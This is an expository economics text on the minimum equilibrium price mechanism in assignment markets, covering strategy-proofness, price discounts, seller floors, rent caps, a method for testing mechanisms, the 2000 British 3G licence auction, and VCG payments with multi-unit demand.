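Under the 2026 theorem, the discount must fail once agents can have any classical preferences, as the following example shows. Suppose agent 4 finds *b* for 7 as good as *a* for 6, but finds *b* for 3 as good as *a* for 4. It then wants *b* when both objects cost 6, and *a* when both cost 4. With the discount, it takes *a*, and one of the others must buy *b* for 6. Suppose this is agent 3, whose true values are 10 for *b* and almost nothing for *a*. If agent 3 reports these values, agent 4 loses the discount and competes for *b*, and the lowest equilibrium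 prices are (6, 7). If agent 3 instead reports the preferences in the table, agent 4 keeps the discount and buys *a*, and agent 3 pays 6 for *b* instead of 7. If the mechanism gives *b* to agent 1 or 2, that agent can gain in the same way.

Preferences without income effects do not allow this particular discount. Only one set of quasilinear values, (6, 6), fits the conditions at 6, so no three different agents can meet them. But Ryan Tierney found a discount that works with three objects and five agents, which Kazumura and colleagues reproduce. Four of the agents have these values:

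| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Agent 3 | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 4 |

The lowest equilibrium prices are then (2, 3, 4) whatever agent 5 wants, but agent 5 may buy at (1, 2, 3). If agent 5 values every object at 5, it gets *a* for 1 instead of 2. The discount is the same for every object, so it does not change which object a quasilinear agent likes best. If agent 5 has the same values as one of the others, both get the discount, and they like at least two objects equally well.

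### Ruling out the discounts

Both mechanisms are anonymous, meaning that if two agents exchange preferences, they also exchange levels of well-being. Requiring anonymity, which is stronger than equal treatment, therefore does not restore uniqueness. The discounts look wrong because they vanish so suddenly. If agent 1 in Tierney's example valued *b* at 3.01 instead of 3, agent 5 would lose its whole discount.

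Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, formalizes this by requiring an agent's well-being to change continuously as preferences change. Tierney proved that with quasilinear preferences, this condition and anonymity rule out envy in any mechanism where no agent can gain by misreporting alone and no pair can misreport so that both gain. If the mechanism also wastes nothing, pays no subsidies and is individually rational, it must be the minimum-price mechanism, by the argument for mechanisms without envy. Tierney left open whether the result needs continuity. The case for continuity is partly practical, since a losing bidder who narrowly misses a large discount would probably find the rule arbitrary.

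When the objects are identical, the five properties do not even guarantee the benchmark. The mechanism that doubles agent 1's price violates anonymity because it singles out one agent. Kazumura and colleagues report a 2012 theorem by Itai Ashlagi and Serizawa that with identical objects and quasilinear preferences, only the minimum-price mechanism satisfies anonymity and the other four properties. Tsuyoshi Adachi showed in 2014 that this is no longer true with income effects. The loans in the discount example show why. The three borrowers never distinguish between *a* and *b*, so the discount works just as well if the two objects are identical. Requiring efficiency again removes the exception, since with identical objects only the minimum-price mechanism satisfies strategy-proofness, efficiency, individual rationality and no subsidy, with or without income effects.

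### When the seller also values the objects

The definition of Pareto efficiency used so far ignores any use the seller may have for an unsold object. A city could build a school on a plot of land that nobody buys. Wakabayashi and colleagues therefore measure the seller's gain as its revenue minus its own values for the objects sold. They also allow any number of agents and objects, a case Morimoto and Serizawa had left open.

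Suppose the seller in the three-agent example values *b* at 7.50 and *a* at nothing. The highest total value is now 17.50, reached when agent 1 gets *a* and the seller keeps *b*. If the seller sets a floor of 7.50 on *b*, the lowest equilibrium prices are (8, 7.50), because agent 2 no longer wants *b* and competes for *a* up to its value of 8. Agent 1's benchmark bundle changes from *a* for 5 to *a* for 8. An unsold object is now priced at its floor instead of at zero.

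Wakabayashi and colleagues proved that only one mechanism is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational for the buyers and pays no subsidies. It charges the lowest equilibrium prices at or above floors that equal the seller's own values. With any other floors, the outcome is inefficient in some market. With a floor of 6 on *b*, agent 2 would buy it for 6, although it is worth 7.50 to the seller. With a floor of 9, set perhaps to raise more revenue, the seller would keep *b* even if an agent valued it at 8.50. If the seller has no use for *b*, a floor of 2 changes nothing in the original example, but it would leave *b* unsold if nobody valued it above 1.

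Efficiency alone does not prevent a seller from selling below its own value. Suppose the seller values each of two objects at 2, and two buyers have each bought one for 1. Each buyer would be equally happy to return the object and end up with a net payment of 1 from the seller. The seller loses 1 on each sale, but it would also lose 1 on each buyer if it undid the sales, so the outcome is efficient. Efficiency and no subsidy ensure that each buyer always pays at least the seller's value only when they are combined with strategy-proofness.

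### When the law caps the prices

Rent control caps prices. *Non-Manipulable House Allocation with Rent Control* (Andersson and Svensson, 2012) reports that about 40 countries had such laws in 2011. If the caps are too low, no allowed prices clear the market. In the paper's model, a priority order then decides who gets a house. This order might come from a queue, a lottery or an assessment of need.

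Andersson and Svensson replace the Walrasian equilibrium with a weaker one, in which an agent may go without a house from its demand set only if every house in that set is priced at its ceiling and has gone to somebody with higher priority. The assignment must also respect the priority order, and no exchange of houses that respects the order may improve on it. They proved that such prices always exist and that one list of prices is again the lowest for every house. Their mechanism charges those prices.

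Suppose the law caps the price of *a* at 4 in the three-agent example, but not the price of *b*. Agents 1 and 2 both want *a* at that price, and agent 3 is last in the queue.

| | No cap | Cap of 4 on *a*, agent 1 first | Cap of 4 on *a*, agent 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of (*a*, *b*) | (5, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Agent 1 | *a*, utility 5 | *a*, utility 6 | *b*, utility 2 |
| Agent 2 | *b*, utility 3 | *b*, utility 3 | *a*, utility 4 |
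| Agent 3 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Total value | 17 | 17 | 14 |

When agent 2 comes first, agent 1 is worse off than with its benchmark bundle, and the total value falls by 3. Agent 1 would pay agent 2 to swap houses, but the cap does not allow that. This is the mismatch between houses and tenants that economists often blame on rent control. The guarantee does not apply here because a priority order violates equal treatment. If agents 1 and 2 had the same preferences, the one with higher priority would do better.

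A cap of 6 on *a* would change nothing, since its lowest equilibrium price is 5. Without caps, the mechanism is the minimum-price mechanism. If the law fixes every rent, the agents choose houses one at a time in order of priority, which is called serial dictatorship. The model also covers jobs with minimum wages, since a wage is a negative price and a lower limit on wages is therefore an upper limit on prices.

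Truthful reporting is not quite safe under caps. *Non-Manipulable House Allocation With Rent Control* (Andersson and Svensson, published in 2014) proves that neither agents nor groups can gain by misreporting for "almost all" combinations of preferences. The 2012 version had left the remaining combinations open. *Non-Manipulable House Allocation with Rent Control Revisited* (2015) showed that an agent can gain in at least one of them, although truth-telling is safe if the possible preferences exclude a small set. Andersson and Svensson's 2018 theorem that only separate floors make equilibrium mechanisms strategy-proof does not apply here, because it assumes that if the sellers accept a price list, they also accept any higher one.

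### Where the benchmark is exact

The table below assumes more agents than objects, a seller who has no use for the objects, and no caps. Every mechanism in it is strategy-proof and individually rational and pays no subsidies, and each column adds further properties. "Exact" means that only the minimum-price mechanism qualifies. "Floor only" means that agents never do worse than under the benchmark but sometimes do better.

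| Possible preferences | Equal treatment and no wastage | Anonymity and no wastage | Pareto efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, all classical | exact | exact | exact |
| Different objects, all classical | exact | exact | exact |
| Different objects, all with non-negative income effects | floor only | floor only | neither efficiency theorem applies |
| Different objects, all quasilinear | floor only | floor only | exact |
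| Identical objects, all quasilinear | agents can do worse | exact | exact |
| Identical objects, all classical | agents can do worse | not exact | exact |

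## Testing a mechanism against the lowest prices

A housing office or a ministry may write its own rules for a sale. Anyone who knows the rules can test them against the benchmark bundles, even if they never mention equilibrium prices. The test has six steps:

1. Confirm that the setting fits. There must be more agents than objects, and each agent may receive at most one. Each agent must know its own preferences and care only about its own bundle. The preferences that agents might have must be varied enough for the guarantee to hold.
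2. Choose some preference profiles, which are lists of one preference for each agent.
3. Compute every agent's benchmark bundle at each profile.
4. Run the mechanism on the same profiles.
5. Express each agent's shortfall or excess in money.
6. If an agent falls short, find out which of the five properties fails, and at which profile.

The auditor invents the profiles, so the test requires no knowledge of real buyers. Good choices include profiles where two agents are identical or where every agent places a low value on one of the objects, because many mechanisms fail there. A mechanism that passes at every chosen profile may still fail at another. For instance, a reserve price of 3 on each object changes nothing in the three-agent example, where the lowest equilibrium prices are (5, 4).

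With quasilinear preferences, the shortfall is the difference in utility. With income effects, it is the refund that would make the agent's actual bundle as good as its benchmark bundle. Suppose agent *i* values (*a*, *b*) at (10, 6), has 4 in cash and repays 2 for every 1 borrowed. In the market with agents *j* and *k*, its benchmark bundle is *a* for 4, but the VCG formula applied to willingness to pay gives it *b* for 1.5. The shortfall is 1.5, because agent *i* would need a full refund to be as well off as with its benchmark bundle. Another measure is how much the price of *a* would have to rise to make the benchmark bundle as bad as the actual one. Here that is 0.75, because agent *i* would have to borrow that amount and repay 1.5. The two measures always agree on whether an agent falls short, but not on the amount. The refund is more practical because it concerns the object the agent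 has.

### Finding the property that fails

A shortfall at one profile may come from a fault that shows only at another. The proof of the guarantee also gives a way to search for that profile. Suppose an agent falls short and its benchmark bundle is object *x* at price *p*. As in the proof, the tester replaces the agent's report with one that favours *x* at *p* but offers only slightly more than *p* for *x* and almost nothing for any other object, within the same small margins. The tester then runs the mechanism again.

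- If an object stays unsold, a payment is negative or an agent would rather have stayed out, the search is over.
- If the agent now gets *x*, it has gained by misreporting, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.
- If another agent gets *x* for *p* or less, give that agent the same new report and run the mechanism once more. Either the two identical agents end up unequally well off, or the mechanism lacks strategy-proofness or pays a subsidy.
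- If another agent gets *x* for more than *p*, that agent is also worse off than with its benchmark bundle. Keep the changed report and continue with this agent.

The search takes at most as many rounds as there are objects.

### Six mechanisms in the three-agent example

The agents value (*a*, *b*) at (10, 6), (8, 7) and (3, 4). The table shows their gains under six mechanisms, with the difference from the benchmark in brackets.

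| Mechanism | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium prices | 5 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Highest equilibrium prices | 0 (−5) | 0 (−3) | 0 | 17 |
| Agent 3 first takes its favourite for free | 2 (−3) | 0 (−3) | 4 (+4) | 8 |
| Reserve price of 6 on each object | 3 (−2) | 1 (−2) | 0 | 13 |
| Lowest prices plus an entry fee of 1 | 4 (−1) | 2 (−1) | −1 (−1) | 12 |
| Lowest prices minus a payment of 1 to everyone | 6 (+1) | 4 (+1) | 1 (+1) | 6 |

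Agent 2 falls short by 3 both under the highest prices and when agent 3 picks first, but for different reasons. Under the highest prices, the search ends in the first round. If agent 1 reports (5.2, 0.1), it gets *a* for 5.2 instead of 10, so the highest-price mechanism is not strategy-proof.

When agent 3 picks first, it takes *b*, and agent 1 outbids agent 2 for *a* at a price of 8. This outcome does not show a violation of equal treatment, because no two agents have the same preferences. Suppose instead that agent 2, whose benchmark bundle is *b* at a price of 4, reports values of (0.1, 4.2). Agent 3 still takes *b* for free. If agent 3 then reports the same values as agent 2, it takes *b* again and gains 4.2 while agent 2 gains nothing, which violates equal treatment.

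With reserve prices of 6, agents 1 and 2 both want *a* at (6, 6), so its price rises to 7, where agent 2 is just as happy with *b*. Both objects are sold at prices (7, 6), but the mechanism can waste an object under other reports. If agent 1 reports (5.2, 0.1), it buys nothing, agent 2 buys *a* for 6, and *b* stays unsold because agent 3 values it at 4, below the reserve price.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the objects are worth to the seller. If the seller could put each object to a use worth 6, keeping *b* in the last market would be efficient. By Wakabayashi and colleagues' result on sellers with their own uses for the objects, (7, 6) would then be the right standard for the original market, and neither winner pays less than these prices.

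The entry fee violates individual rationality at the original profile, since agent 3 pays 1 and gets nothing. If the seller charged the fee only to winners, agent 3 would gain 0 and there would be no violation at this profile. The search would still find a violation when agent 1 reports (5.2, 0.1), because agent 1 then pays 5 plus the fee for *a*, which is 0.8 more than its reported value.

### Objects withheld and payments to losers

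Sellers may have an incentive to break the rules because doing so can raise revenue. In an example from Kazumura and colleagues, three agents value each of two objects at 5, 4 and 1 respectively. At the lowest equilibrium prices, (1, 1), the first two agents gain 4 and 3, and the seller earns 2. If the seller instead keeps one object and sells the other in a second-price auction, the first agent pays 4 and gains 1, and the second gains nothing. Revenue doubles to 4, but the first two agents each gain 3 less than at the lowest equilibrium prices. Of the 6 they lose together, the seller gets only 2. The other 4 is lost because the second agent no longer gets an object it values at 4.

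A seller can also earn more by favouring one agent. Suppose a seller offers an object to agent 1 for 6 and, if agent 1 declines, gives it to agent 2 for free. When the agents' values are 10 and 4, the seller earns 6 instead of the second-highest value, 4, and agent 1 gains 2 less than at a price of 4. This mechanism violates equal treatment. If both agents value the object at 5, agent 1 declines and gains nothing, while agent 2 gains 5.

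Kazumura and colleagues' example of a subsidy is less obvious, because paying a loser seems an unlikely way to earn more. In the version below, agent 1 gets the single object only if its value is more than twice agent 2's:

- If agent 1 gets the object, it pays one and a half times agent 2's value, and agent 2 pays nothing.
- Otherwise, agent 2 gets the object for half of agent 1's value, and agent 1 receives half of agent 2's value in cash.

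| Values of agents 1 and 2 | Who gets the object | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Revenue | Revenue at the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | Agent 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 and 8 | Agent 2 | −4 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 and 10 | Agent 2 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 and 1,000 | Agent 2 | −500 | 1 | −499 | 2 |

Neither agent can gain by lying. With values of 10 and 4, agent 1 chooses between the object for 6 and 2 in cash, and its report cannot change these terms. Agents with equal values gain equally, nobody loses by taking part, and the object is always sold. But at the first profile, agent 1 pays 2 more than its benchmark price. This profile alone shows no violation of any property. The search finds the subsidy in one run, in which agent 1 reports a value of 4.2, agent 2 gets the object, and agent 1 receives 2. The last row shows that the seller's losses have no limit, so the mechanism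 also violates the weaker no-bankruptcy condition.

### Reading an excess

When an agent does better than its benchmark, the conclusion depends on which preferences agents may have. If they may have any classical preferences, only the minimum-price mechanism has all five properties, so the mechanism being tested must violate at least one of them, at this preference profile or another. The violation is harder to find than when an agent does worse than its benchmark, because the uniqueness proof doesn't provide a comparably short search.

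If the seller is sure that preferences are quasilinear, an excess alone doesn't prove a breach, because some discount mechanisms have all five properties and sometimes charge an agent less than its benchmark price. A seller who lets agent 1 have *a* for 4.50 may be giving up revenue without violating any of these properties. An excess is still a breach if there is only one object or if the seller has also promised Pareto efficiency. A shortfall for another agent at the same profile also proves a breach. For example, when agent 3 picks first, two other agents' shortfalls of 3 each prove a breach, though agent 3's excess of 4 would not do so by itself.

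### What an agent can claim to deserve

An agent who does worse than the benchmark can object that the seller has broken one of the five properties, but this objection is only as strong as the case for those properties. Claiming that the agent deserves its benchmark bundle regardless of what the seller has promised requires a separate principle.

One candidate is marginal contribution. With quasilinear preferences, each agent's benchmark gain equals what it adds to the total, which is 5 for agent 1. But this contribution depends on who else takes part. It falls to zero once the fourth agent with values (10, 7) joins, although agent 1 values *a* as much as before. An agent's gain then seems to depend as much on luck as on merit. The principle supports the seller's side equally well, since removing both objects would reduce the total to zero. With income effects, the value an agent adds is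 no longer a single sum of money, so the principle loses its clear meaning.

Equal treatment is an older idea, which Kazumura and colleagues trace to Aristotle, for whom justice was "equality for those who are equal, and not for all". This definition leaves open in what respect people must be equal. In an assignment market, equals are agents with the same preferences over bundles, including how much they are willing to pay. They need not have the same income, needs or history on a waiting list.

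When agent 3 takes *b* for free, agent 1 can object on grounds of envy, because agent 1 gains only 2 but would gain 6 in agent 3's place. But nobody envies anybody at (5, 4), at (10, 7) or at any other equilibrium prices, so the no-envy principle does not favour the lowest prices over the others. Only the lowest prices make truthful reporting safe, which is a reason to adopt a rule that uses them but does not show that a buyer deserves the money.

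The most serious objection to all three principles is that willingness to pay reflects wealth. Suppose a flat is worth 10 to each of two households. One has 10 in cash. The other has 4 in cash and must repay 2 for every 1 it borrows, so it would pay at most 7. The richer household gets the flat for 7. The poorer household has no complaint under any of the five properties, and it does not envy the richer one, because it would gain nothing by buying the flat at 7.

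For companies, there is a partial reply to this objection. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the team that designed the 3G auction, argue that the bidder with the better business plan will generally value a licence more, though they accept that this need not be true. A company that lacks cash can also look for investors, but a poor household usually cannot, so the reply hardly applies to households. A government could instead give the poorer household 6 before the sale, after which it too would bid up to 10. The benchmark would then reflect the new distribution of money, but it would not show whether the grant is fair.

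The benchmark does not account for need either. A housing office can restrict a sale to families who qualify, and the benchmark then applies among those families, but it treats a family that barely qualifies the same as one in desperate need. Ranking families by need violates equal treatment, as do the priority orders used under rent control. Kazumura and colleagues defend equal treatment by arguing that a public body invites criticism if it favours particular firms when selling spectrum or development rights. That argument is convincing for sales to firms, but much less so for sales of flats to families.

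The benchmark also favors the buyers over the seller. At the lowest prices in the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 keep 8 of the 17 in value that the market creates. When the seller is a government, the public must replace that money with taxes, which discourage work and cause other losses. Binmore and Klemperer cite an estimate by Martin Feldstein that each extra dollar of income tax in the United States costs the economy two more dollars, and consider 33 cents more typical. Even at 33 cents, leaving 8 with the buyers would cost the public about 2.6 on top of the 8.

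One reply is that a seller cannot collect the 8 simply by announcing higher prices, because it would have to give up one of the five properties, and buyers who can gain by lying may hide their values. A seller may still prefer to set a reserve price and occasionally leave an object unsold. Another reply is that the seller has a limited claim. Wakabayashi and colleagues show that if the ban on subsidies is replaced by a requirement that no object sell for less than it is worth to the seller, their mechanism, with price floors equal to the seller's own values, is still the only one that qualifies. The seller then never loses on a sale, but has no right to a share of the remaining gains.

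### Equal well-being as a rival standard

Pazner and Schmeidler proposed a more demanding idea of equality in 1978. An outcome is egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle, called the reference bundle, that every agent finds as good as its own. Agents may hold different bundles, but each is as well off as if all had received the reference bundle.

The benchmark usually fails this standard. At prices (5, 4) in the three-agent example, agent 3 has nothing, which it finds exactly as good as *a* for 3 or *b* for 4. Agent 1 has a utility of 5 but would get 7 from *a* for 3 and 2 from *b* for 4, so no bundle is exactly as good for both agents as what they have. The highest prices, (10, 7), meet the standard because everyone gains zero and so finds its own bundle exactly as good as "nothing for 0". An outcome in which no buyer gains anything can therefore meet the standard when the lowest prices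 do not.

*Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* studies sales of identical objects through mechanisms that satisfy egalitarian equivalence, strategy-proofness, individual rationality and no subsidy. Suppose three agents value a single painting at 10, 7 and 4. At the benchmark price of 7, the first agent gains 3 and the others gain nothing. No reference bundle exists, because the two losers would be indifferent to buying at different prices. Every mechanism that meets all the requirements sells nothing here, since it can sell only when all agents below the winning ranks have the same value. No such mechanism is therefore efficient when at least two agents must go without. With exactly one loser, efficiency is compatible with the requirements. If there were two copies of the painting, both would sell for 4, and all three agents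 would be as well off as if they had bought a painting for 4.

Shinozaki found in 2022 that different objects also stay unassigned in many cases. Weakening strategy-proofness so that the seller only has to rule out obviously profitable lies helps a little. Efficient and egalitarian-equivalent mechanisms then exist, but they mostly charge winners their full values. They meet the weaker requirement only because a truthful agent could pay nothing, which happens if all the losers' values are zero.

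The standard also does not prevent envy. Suppose two identical objects are for sale and three agents value them at 10, 10 and 5. A mechanism with all four properties may sell one object to the third agent for 5, leave the first two agents with nothing and keep the other object. All three agents then gain the same amount, zero, but the first two would each gain 5 from buying the object at the third agent's price. At the benchmark prices, both would have bought an object for 5. The benchmark is a more useful standard for a seller who wants to sell.

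### The British licence auction of 2000

The British sale of third-generation mobile licences, often cited as an example of this kind of market, shows how much of the test an outsider can carry out. Bidders raised prices on five licences at once. To stay in, a bidder had to hold the top bid on one licence or make a new top bid. The sale ended after 150 rounds, when only five bidders remained. The National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001) lists the prices. In the table, "paired" spectrum carries signals both to and from a phone, while unpaired spectrum works in one direction and is worth much less.

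| Licence | Paired spectrum | Unpaired spectrum | Winner | Reserve price (£ billion) | Final price (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 15 MHz | 5 MHz | TIW | 0.125 | 4.385 |
| B | 2 × 15 MHz | none | Vodafone | 0.107 | 5.964 |
| C | 2 × 10 MHz | 5 MHz | BT | 0.089 | 4.030 |
| D | 2 × 10 MHz | 5 MHz | One2One | 0.089 | 4.004 |
| E | 2 × 10 MHz | 5 MHz | Orange | 0.089 | 4.095 |

Several conditions clearly held. There were 13 bidders for five licences, nobody could win more than one, all five licences were sold, and no bidder received money. The rules were also close to those of an auction that ends near the lowest equilibrium prices when bidders have fixed values and always bid on the licence that offers them the most surplus. However, the bid increments were large. Even at the end, a new bid had to be about 1.5 per cent higher than the last, or £60 million on a price of £4 billion.

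Equal treatment failed because only newcomers could bid for licence A, which the government reserved to bring a fifth company into a market that four firms already shared. As a result, Vodafone paid about £1.6 billion more than TIW for a licence with the same paired spectrum but without the unpaired spectrum that TIW received. Unless extra spectrum is a burden, Vodafone would have preferred TIW's licence at TIW's price, so we can detect envy without knowing anybody's values. The restriction may still have been a good policy. Binmore and Klemperer point out that phone users, who benefit from more competition, are not represented in an auction for licences. The benchmark leaves out their gains too.

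Whether an auction satisfies the no-wastage condition also depends on its rules. The government was committed to its reserve prices, so a licence could have gone unsold, but bids were so high that the reserves never mattered. In November 2000, the same agency offered 42 regional broadband licences, again with reserve prices, and 26 went unsold. The benchmark does not apply there because bidders could win several licences, but the sale shows that reserve prices can leave licences unsold when demand is weak.

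Other conditions concern the bidders themselves:

- Preferences were probably not varied enough for the guarantee to hold. At equal prices, almost any phone company would choose a large licence over a small one, and C, D and E were nearly identical.
- Bidders did not care only about their own bundles. An existing operator without a licence would have had to compete with rivals offering a better service, so the cost of losing depended on who won. Vodafone also owned Orange during the auction, after taking over its German parent company, and had promised to sell it. Binmore and Klemperer's team calculated that this would hardly affect efficiency.
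- Some bidders did not have fixed values or budgets. Companies had sought funding of up to £2 billion per licence, and five of the nine newcomers left at around that price. Others used the seven weeks to get approval for higher bids, and they gained confidence from seeing their rivals bid.

*Strange Bids* (Börgers and Dustmann, 2005) also showed that several companies departed strongly from straightforward bidding with fixed values. The extra value that some of them placed on a large licence seemed to change dramatically during the auction. The earlier *Rationalizing the UMTS Spectrum Bids* (Börgers and Dustmann, 2002) tested whether bidders learned from one another or cared about who else would win, and found only weak evidence for some of these explanations.

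Nobody can compute the benchmark bundles without knowing the bidders' preferences, or say how much any company gained or lost against them. Neither the National Audit Office nor the agency that ran the auction saw the winners' business plans. A winner's bids show only that the licence seemed worth at least its price. Losers' bids show more, because losers stop when the price gets too high. NTL, the last bidder to drop out, bid up to £4.278 billion for licence A, then moved to the smaller licences and left when they cost about £4 billion. This fits a chain of indifference at the lowest prices, with NTL as the agent who gets nothing. Licence B would be connected to NTL through BT, which competed for B until almost the end and then settled for C.

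There is also evidence, though not proof, that the licences went to the companies that valued them most. Klemperer (2002), in *Some Observations on the British and German 3G Telecom Auctions*, notes that in eight western European auctions of this kind, only one of thirty existing operators failed to win a licence, which suggests that existing operators generally had the highest values. The new entrant also seems to have paid less than its licence was worth to others. Hutchison, TIW's main owner, sold a 35 per cent share within about ten weeks at a price that valued the whole licence at about £6 billion.

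Whether Vodafone paid too much depends on BT's motives, which cannot be inferred from its bids alone. From round 99 onwards, BT bid up licence B until it cost about 50 per cent more than a small licence, and after the auction it said that it had deliberately raised Vodafone's price. Klemperer finds this plausible, since a poorer Vodafone would be a weaker rival in later auctions, and BT's managers would look better if Vodafone paid as much for each unit of spectrum as they did. Licence C cost £4.03 billion. If BT valued B at only £1 billion more than C, a price of about £5.03 billion for B would have been enough to keep BT away, provided no other bidder wanted B at that price, so Vodafone paid roughly £0.9 billion too much. If BT instead valued B at £1.9 billion more than C, Vodafone paid about the right price.

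## Agents who want more than one object

The case for the minimum equilibrium prices depends on each agent taking at most one object. Suppose instead that a seller has two identical units. Agent 1 values a first unit at 10 and a second at 6, and agent 2 values one unit at 5 and has no use for another. Below a price of 5 per unit, the two agents together want three units. At 5, agent 2 is just as happy buying nothing, so 5 is the lowest price that clears the market. Agent 1 buys both units for a total of 10 and gains 6.

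If agent 1 asks for only one unit, the two agents ask for one unit each, so the price falls to zero and agent 1 gains 10. This is demand reduction, in which an agent gives up some units to pay less for the rest.

| | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain | Revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest clearing price, truthful reports | 6 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Lowest clearing price, agent 1 asks for one unit | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
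| VCG mechanism, truthful reports | 11 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

The proof that no agent can gain by misreporting when each wants only one object relies on counting agents. It fails here because agent 1 accounts for two of the three demands. When agent 1 withdraws one of them, two units are enough for everybody.

Under the VCG mechanism, agent 1 pays 5 for both units, because agent 2 loses 5 when agent 1 takes them. Lying does not help, since asking for one unit would give agent 1 a gain of 10 instead of 11. VCG payments no longer equal the lowest prices because, if agent 1 left, agent 2 would take one unit at 5 but nobody would take the other.

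An agent never pays less at equilibrium prices than under the VCG mechanism. The other agents' gains plus the prices of all objects add up to at least the highest total value those agents could reach on their own. The agent's gain is therefore at most its marginal contribution, which is its gain under the VCG mechanism.

### Substitutes and complements

Agent 1's preferences satisfy a condition called gross substitutes. When some prices rise, an agent who meets this condition still wants any object it wanted before whose price has not changed. Agents who want only one object meet the condition, and so do agents who value a bundle at the sum of its objects' values. With identical units and quasilinear preferences, the condition means that an extra unit is never worth more than the one before.

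If all agents have quasilinear preferences with gross substitutes, equilibrium prices exist, and one list of them is lowest for every object. *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities* (Gul and Stacchetti, 2000) extends the step-by-step auction of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor to these markets, and the extended auction also ends at the lowest equilibrium prices. Truthful answers form an equilibrium of the auction if these prices equal the VCG payments. In general they differ, and no ascending auction makes truthful answers an equilibrium for all preferences with gross substitutes.

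Gul and Stacchetti proved in 1999 that VCG payments again equal the minimum Walrasian prices when the market contains enough copies of each agent and object. In the example, two copies are enough. The market then has four units, two larger agents who each value a first unit at 10 and a second at 6, and two smaller agents who each value one unit at 5. If one of the larger agents left, the two smaller ones would take its units and gain 10 in total, so its VCG payment is 10, the same as the price of two units at 5 each.

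Objects can also be complements, which are worth more together than apart. Suppose agent 1 values the pair of *a* and *b* at 3 but has no use for either alone, and agent 2 values either object at 2 and wants only one. The best assignment gives the pair to agent 1. Agent 2 is willing to go without an object only if each costs at least 2. At those prices the pair costs at least 4, so agent 1 will not buy it and no prices clear the market. Gul and Stacchetti showed that gross substitutes is the largest class of preferences that includes all single-object preferences and guarantees an equilibrium.

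### How much value understated demand destroys

When agent 1 asks for one unit, the total value falls only from 16 to 15. Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues (2013), in *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism*, asked how bad such losses can get. They proved that the agents always realise at least a quarter of the highest possible total value under these conditions:

1. All preferences are quasilinear with gross substitutes, and agents may report any such preferences.
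2. The reports form a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing its own report while the others keep theirs.
3. No agent submits a report that could make it pay more than its objects are worth to it, whatever the others report.
4. The mechanism chooses the assignment with the highest total reported value and charges nobody more than the reported value of what it receives.

The bound does not depend on the number of agents or objects, and it covers every mechanism that charges equilibrium prices for the reported values. It also holds on average when agents know only the probability distribution of the others' values, even if those values are correlated.

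The condition on risky reports is necessary. Suppose two agents value a painting at 1 and 0.01. If the second bids 10 and the first bids 0 in a second-price auction, neither can gain by changing its bid, and almost all the value is lost. The bound weakens gradually as agents take larger risks. For example, if their reports could make them pay up to one and a half times what their objects are worth to them, the bound falls from a quarter to a fifth.

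In Babaioff and colleagues' example of demand reduction, one agent values each of two objects at 2, and the other wants only one object and values either at slightly more than 1. If the first agent asks for only one object, both prices fall to zero and about a quarter of the value is lost. Their worst example loses about half, and in it each agent wants only one object. The agents value (*a*, *b*) at (1.9, 1) and (1, 1.9), but report (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each gets its less preferred object for free and gains 1. Either agent could get its preferred object by paying 1, but would then gain only 0.9. The total value is therefore 2 instead of 3.8. This bad equilibrium exists even though truthful reporting is safe for both agents. The guaranteed share for the VCG mechanism is one half, which this example nearly reaches.

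These bounds apply to total value, not revenue. When the mechanism charges the lowest clearing prices, some equilibrium always reaches the highest total value, but the seller may earn nothing in it. In the two-unit market, for example, agent 1 could report a value of 5 for each unit while agent 2 reports zero. Agent 1 then gets both units for free, and agent 2 cannot gain by bidding because a unit would cost it 5.

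### When VCG payments are too low to be competitive

A seller could abandon market-clearing prices and use the VCG mechanism, under which bidders cannot gain by misreporting their values. But VCG payments may be so low that the seller and a losing bidder would both prefer a separate deal. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) gives an example from the American broadcast spectrum auction of 2016–17. One stage of the auction assigned specific frequency blocks to the winners and charged VCG payments for them. In an area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for its blocks and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million, and neither paid anything. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for a block that U.S. Cellular received for free. The government and Dish would both have gained from a sale of that block at any positive price below Dish's bid.

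An outcome is stable, or in the core, if no group made up of the seller and some buyers can do better by trading among themselves. Shapley and Shubik showed that when preferences are quasilinear and each buyer wants one object, the stable outcomes are exactly the equilibrium outcomes, so the VCG outcome is always stable. When buyers want several objects, the VCG outcome can be unstable. Suppose buyer 1 values the pair of *a* and *b* at 2 but either object alone at 0, buyer 2 values *a* at 2, and buyer 3 values *b* at 2. The VCG mechanism gives *a* to buyer 2 and *b* to buyer 3. Buyer 2 pays nothing because the highest total value without buyer 2 is 2, which buyer 3 receives anyway, and buyer 3 pays nothing for the same reason. The seller and buyer 1 would both do better by trading the pair at a price between 0 and 2.

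This market does have equilibrium prices. They are all the lists in which neither object costs more than 2 and the two prices add up to at least 2, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both equilibria. Taking the lower price for each object gives (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium because two buyers want each object. The seller earns at least 2 in every equilibrium, but no equilibrium has the lowest price for both objects, so the benchmark does not exist.

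The VCG outcome is stable exactly when buyers are substitutes for one another, meaning that removing any group of buyers lowers the highest total by at least the sum of the losses from removing each member alone. The market with three buyers violates this condition. Removing buyers 2 and 3 together lowers the total by 2, but removing either one alone also lowers it by 2, so the sum is 4. If every buyer's preferences satisfy gross substitutes, buyers are always substitutes.

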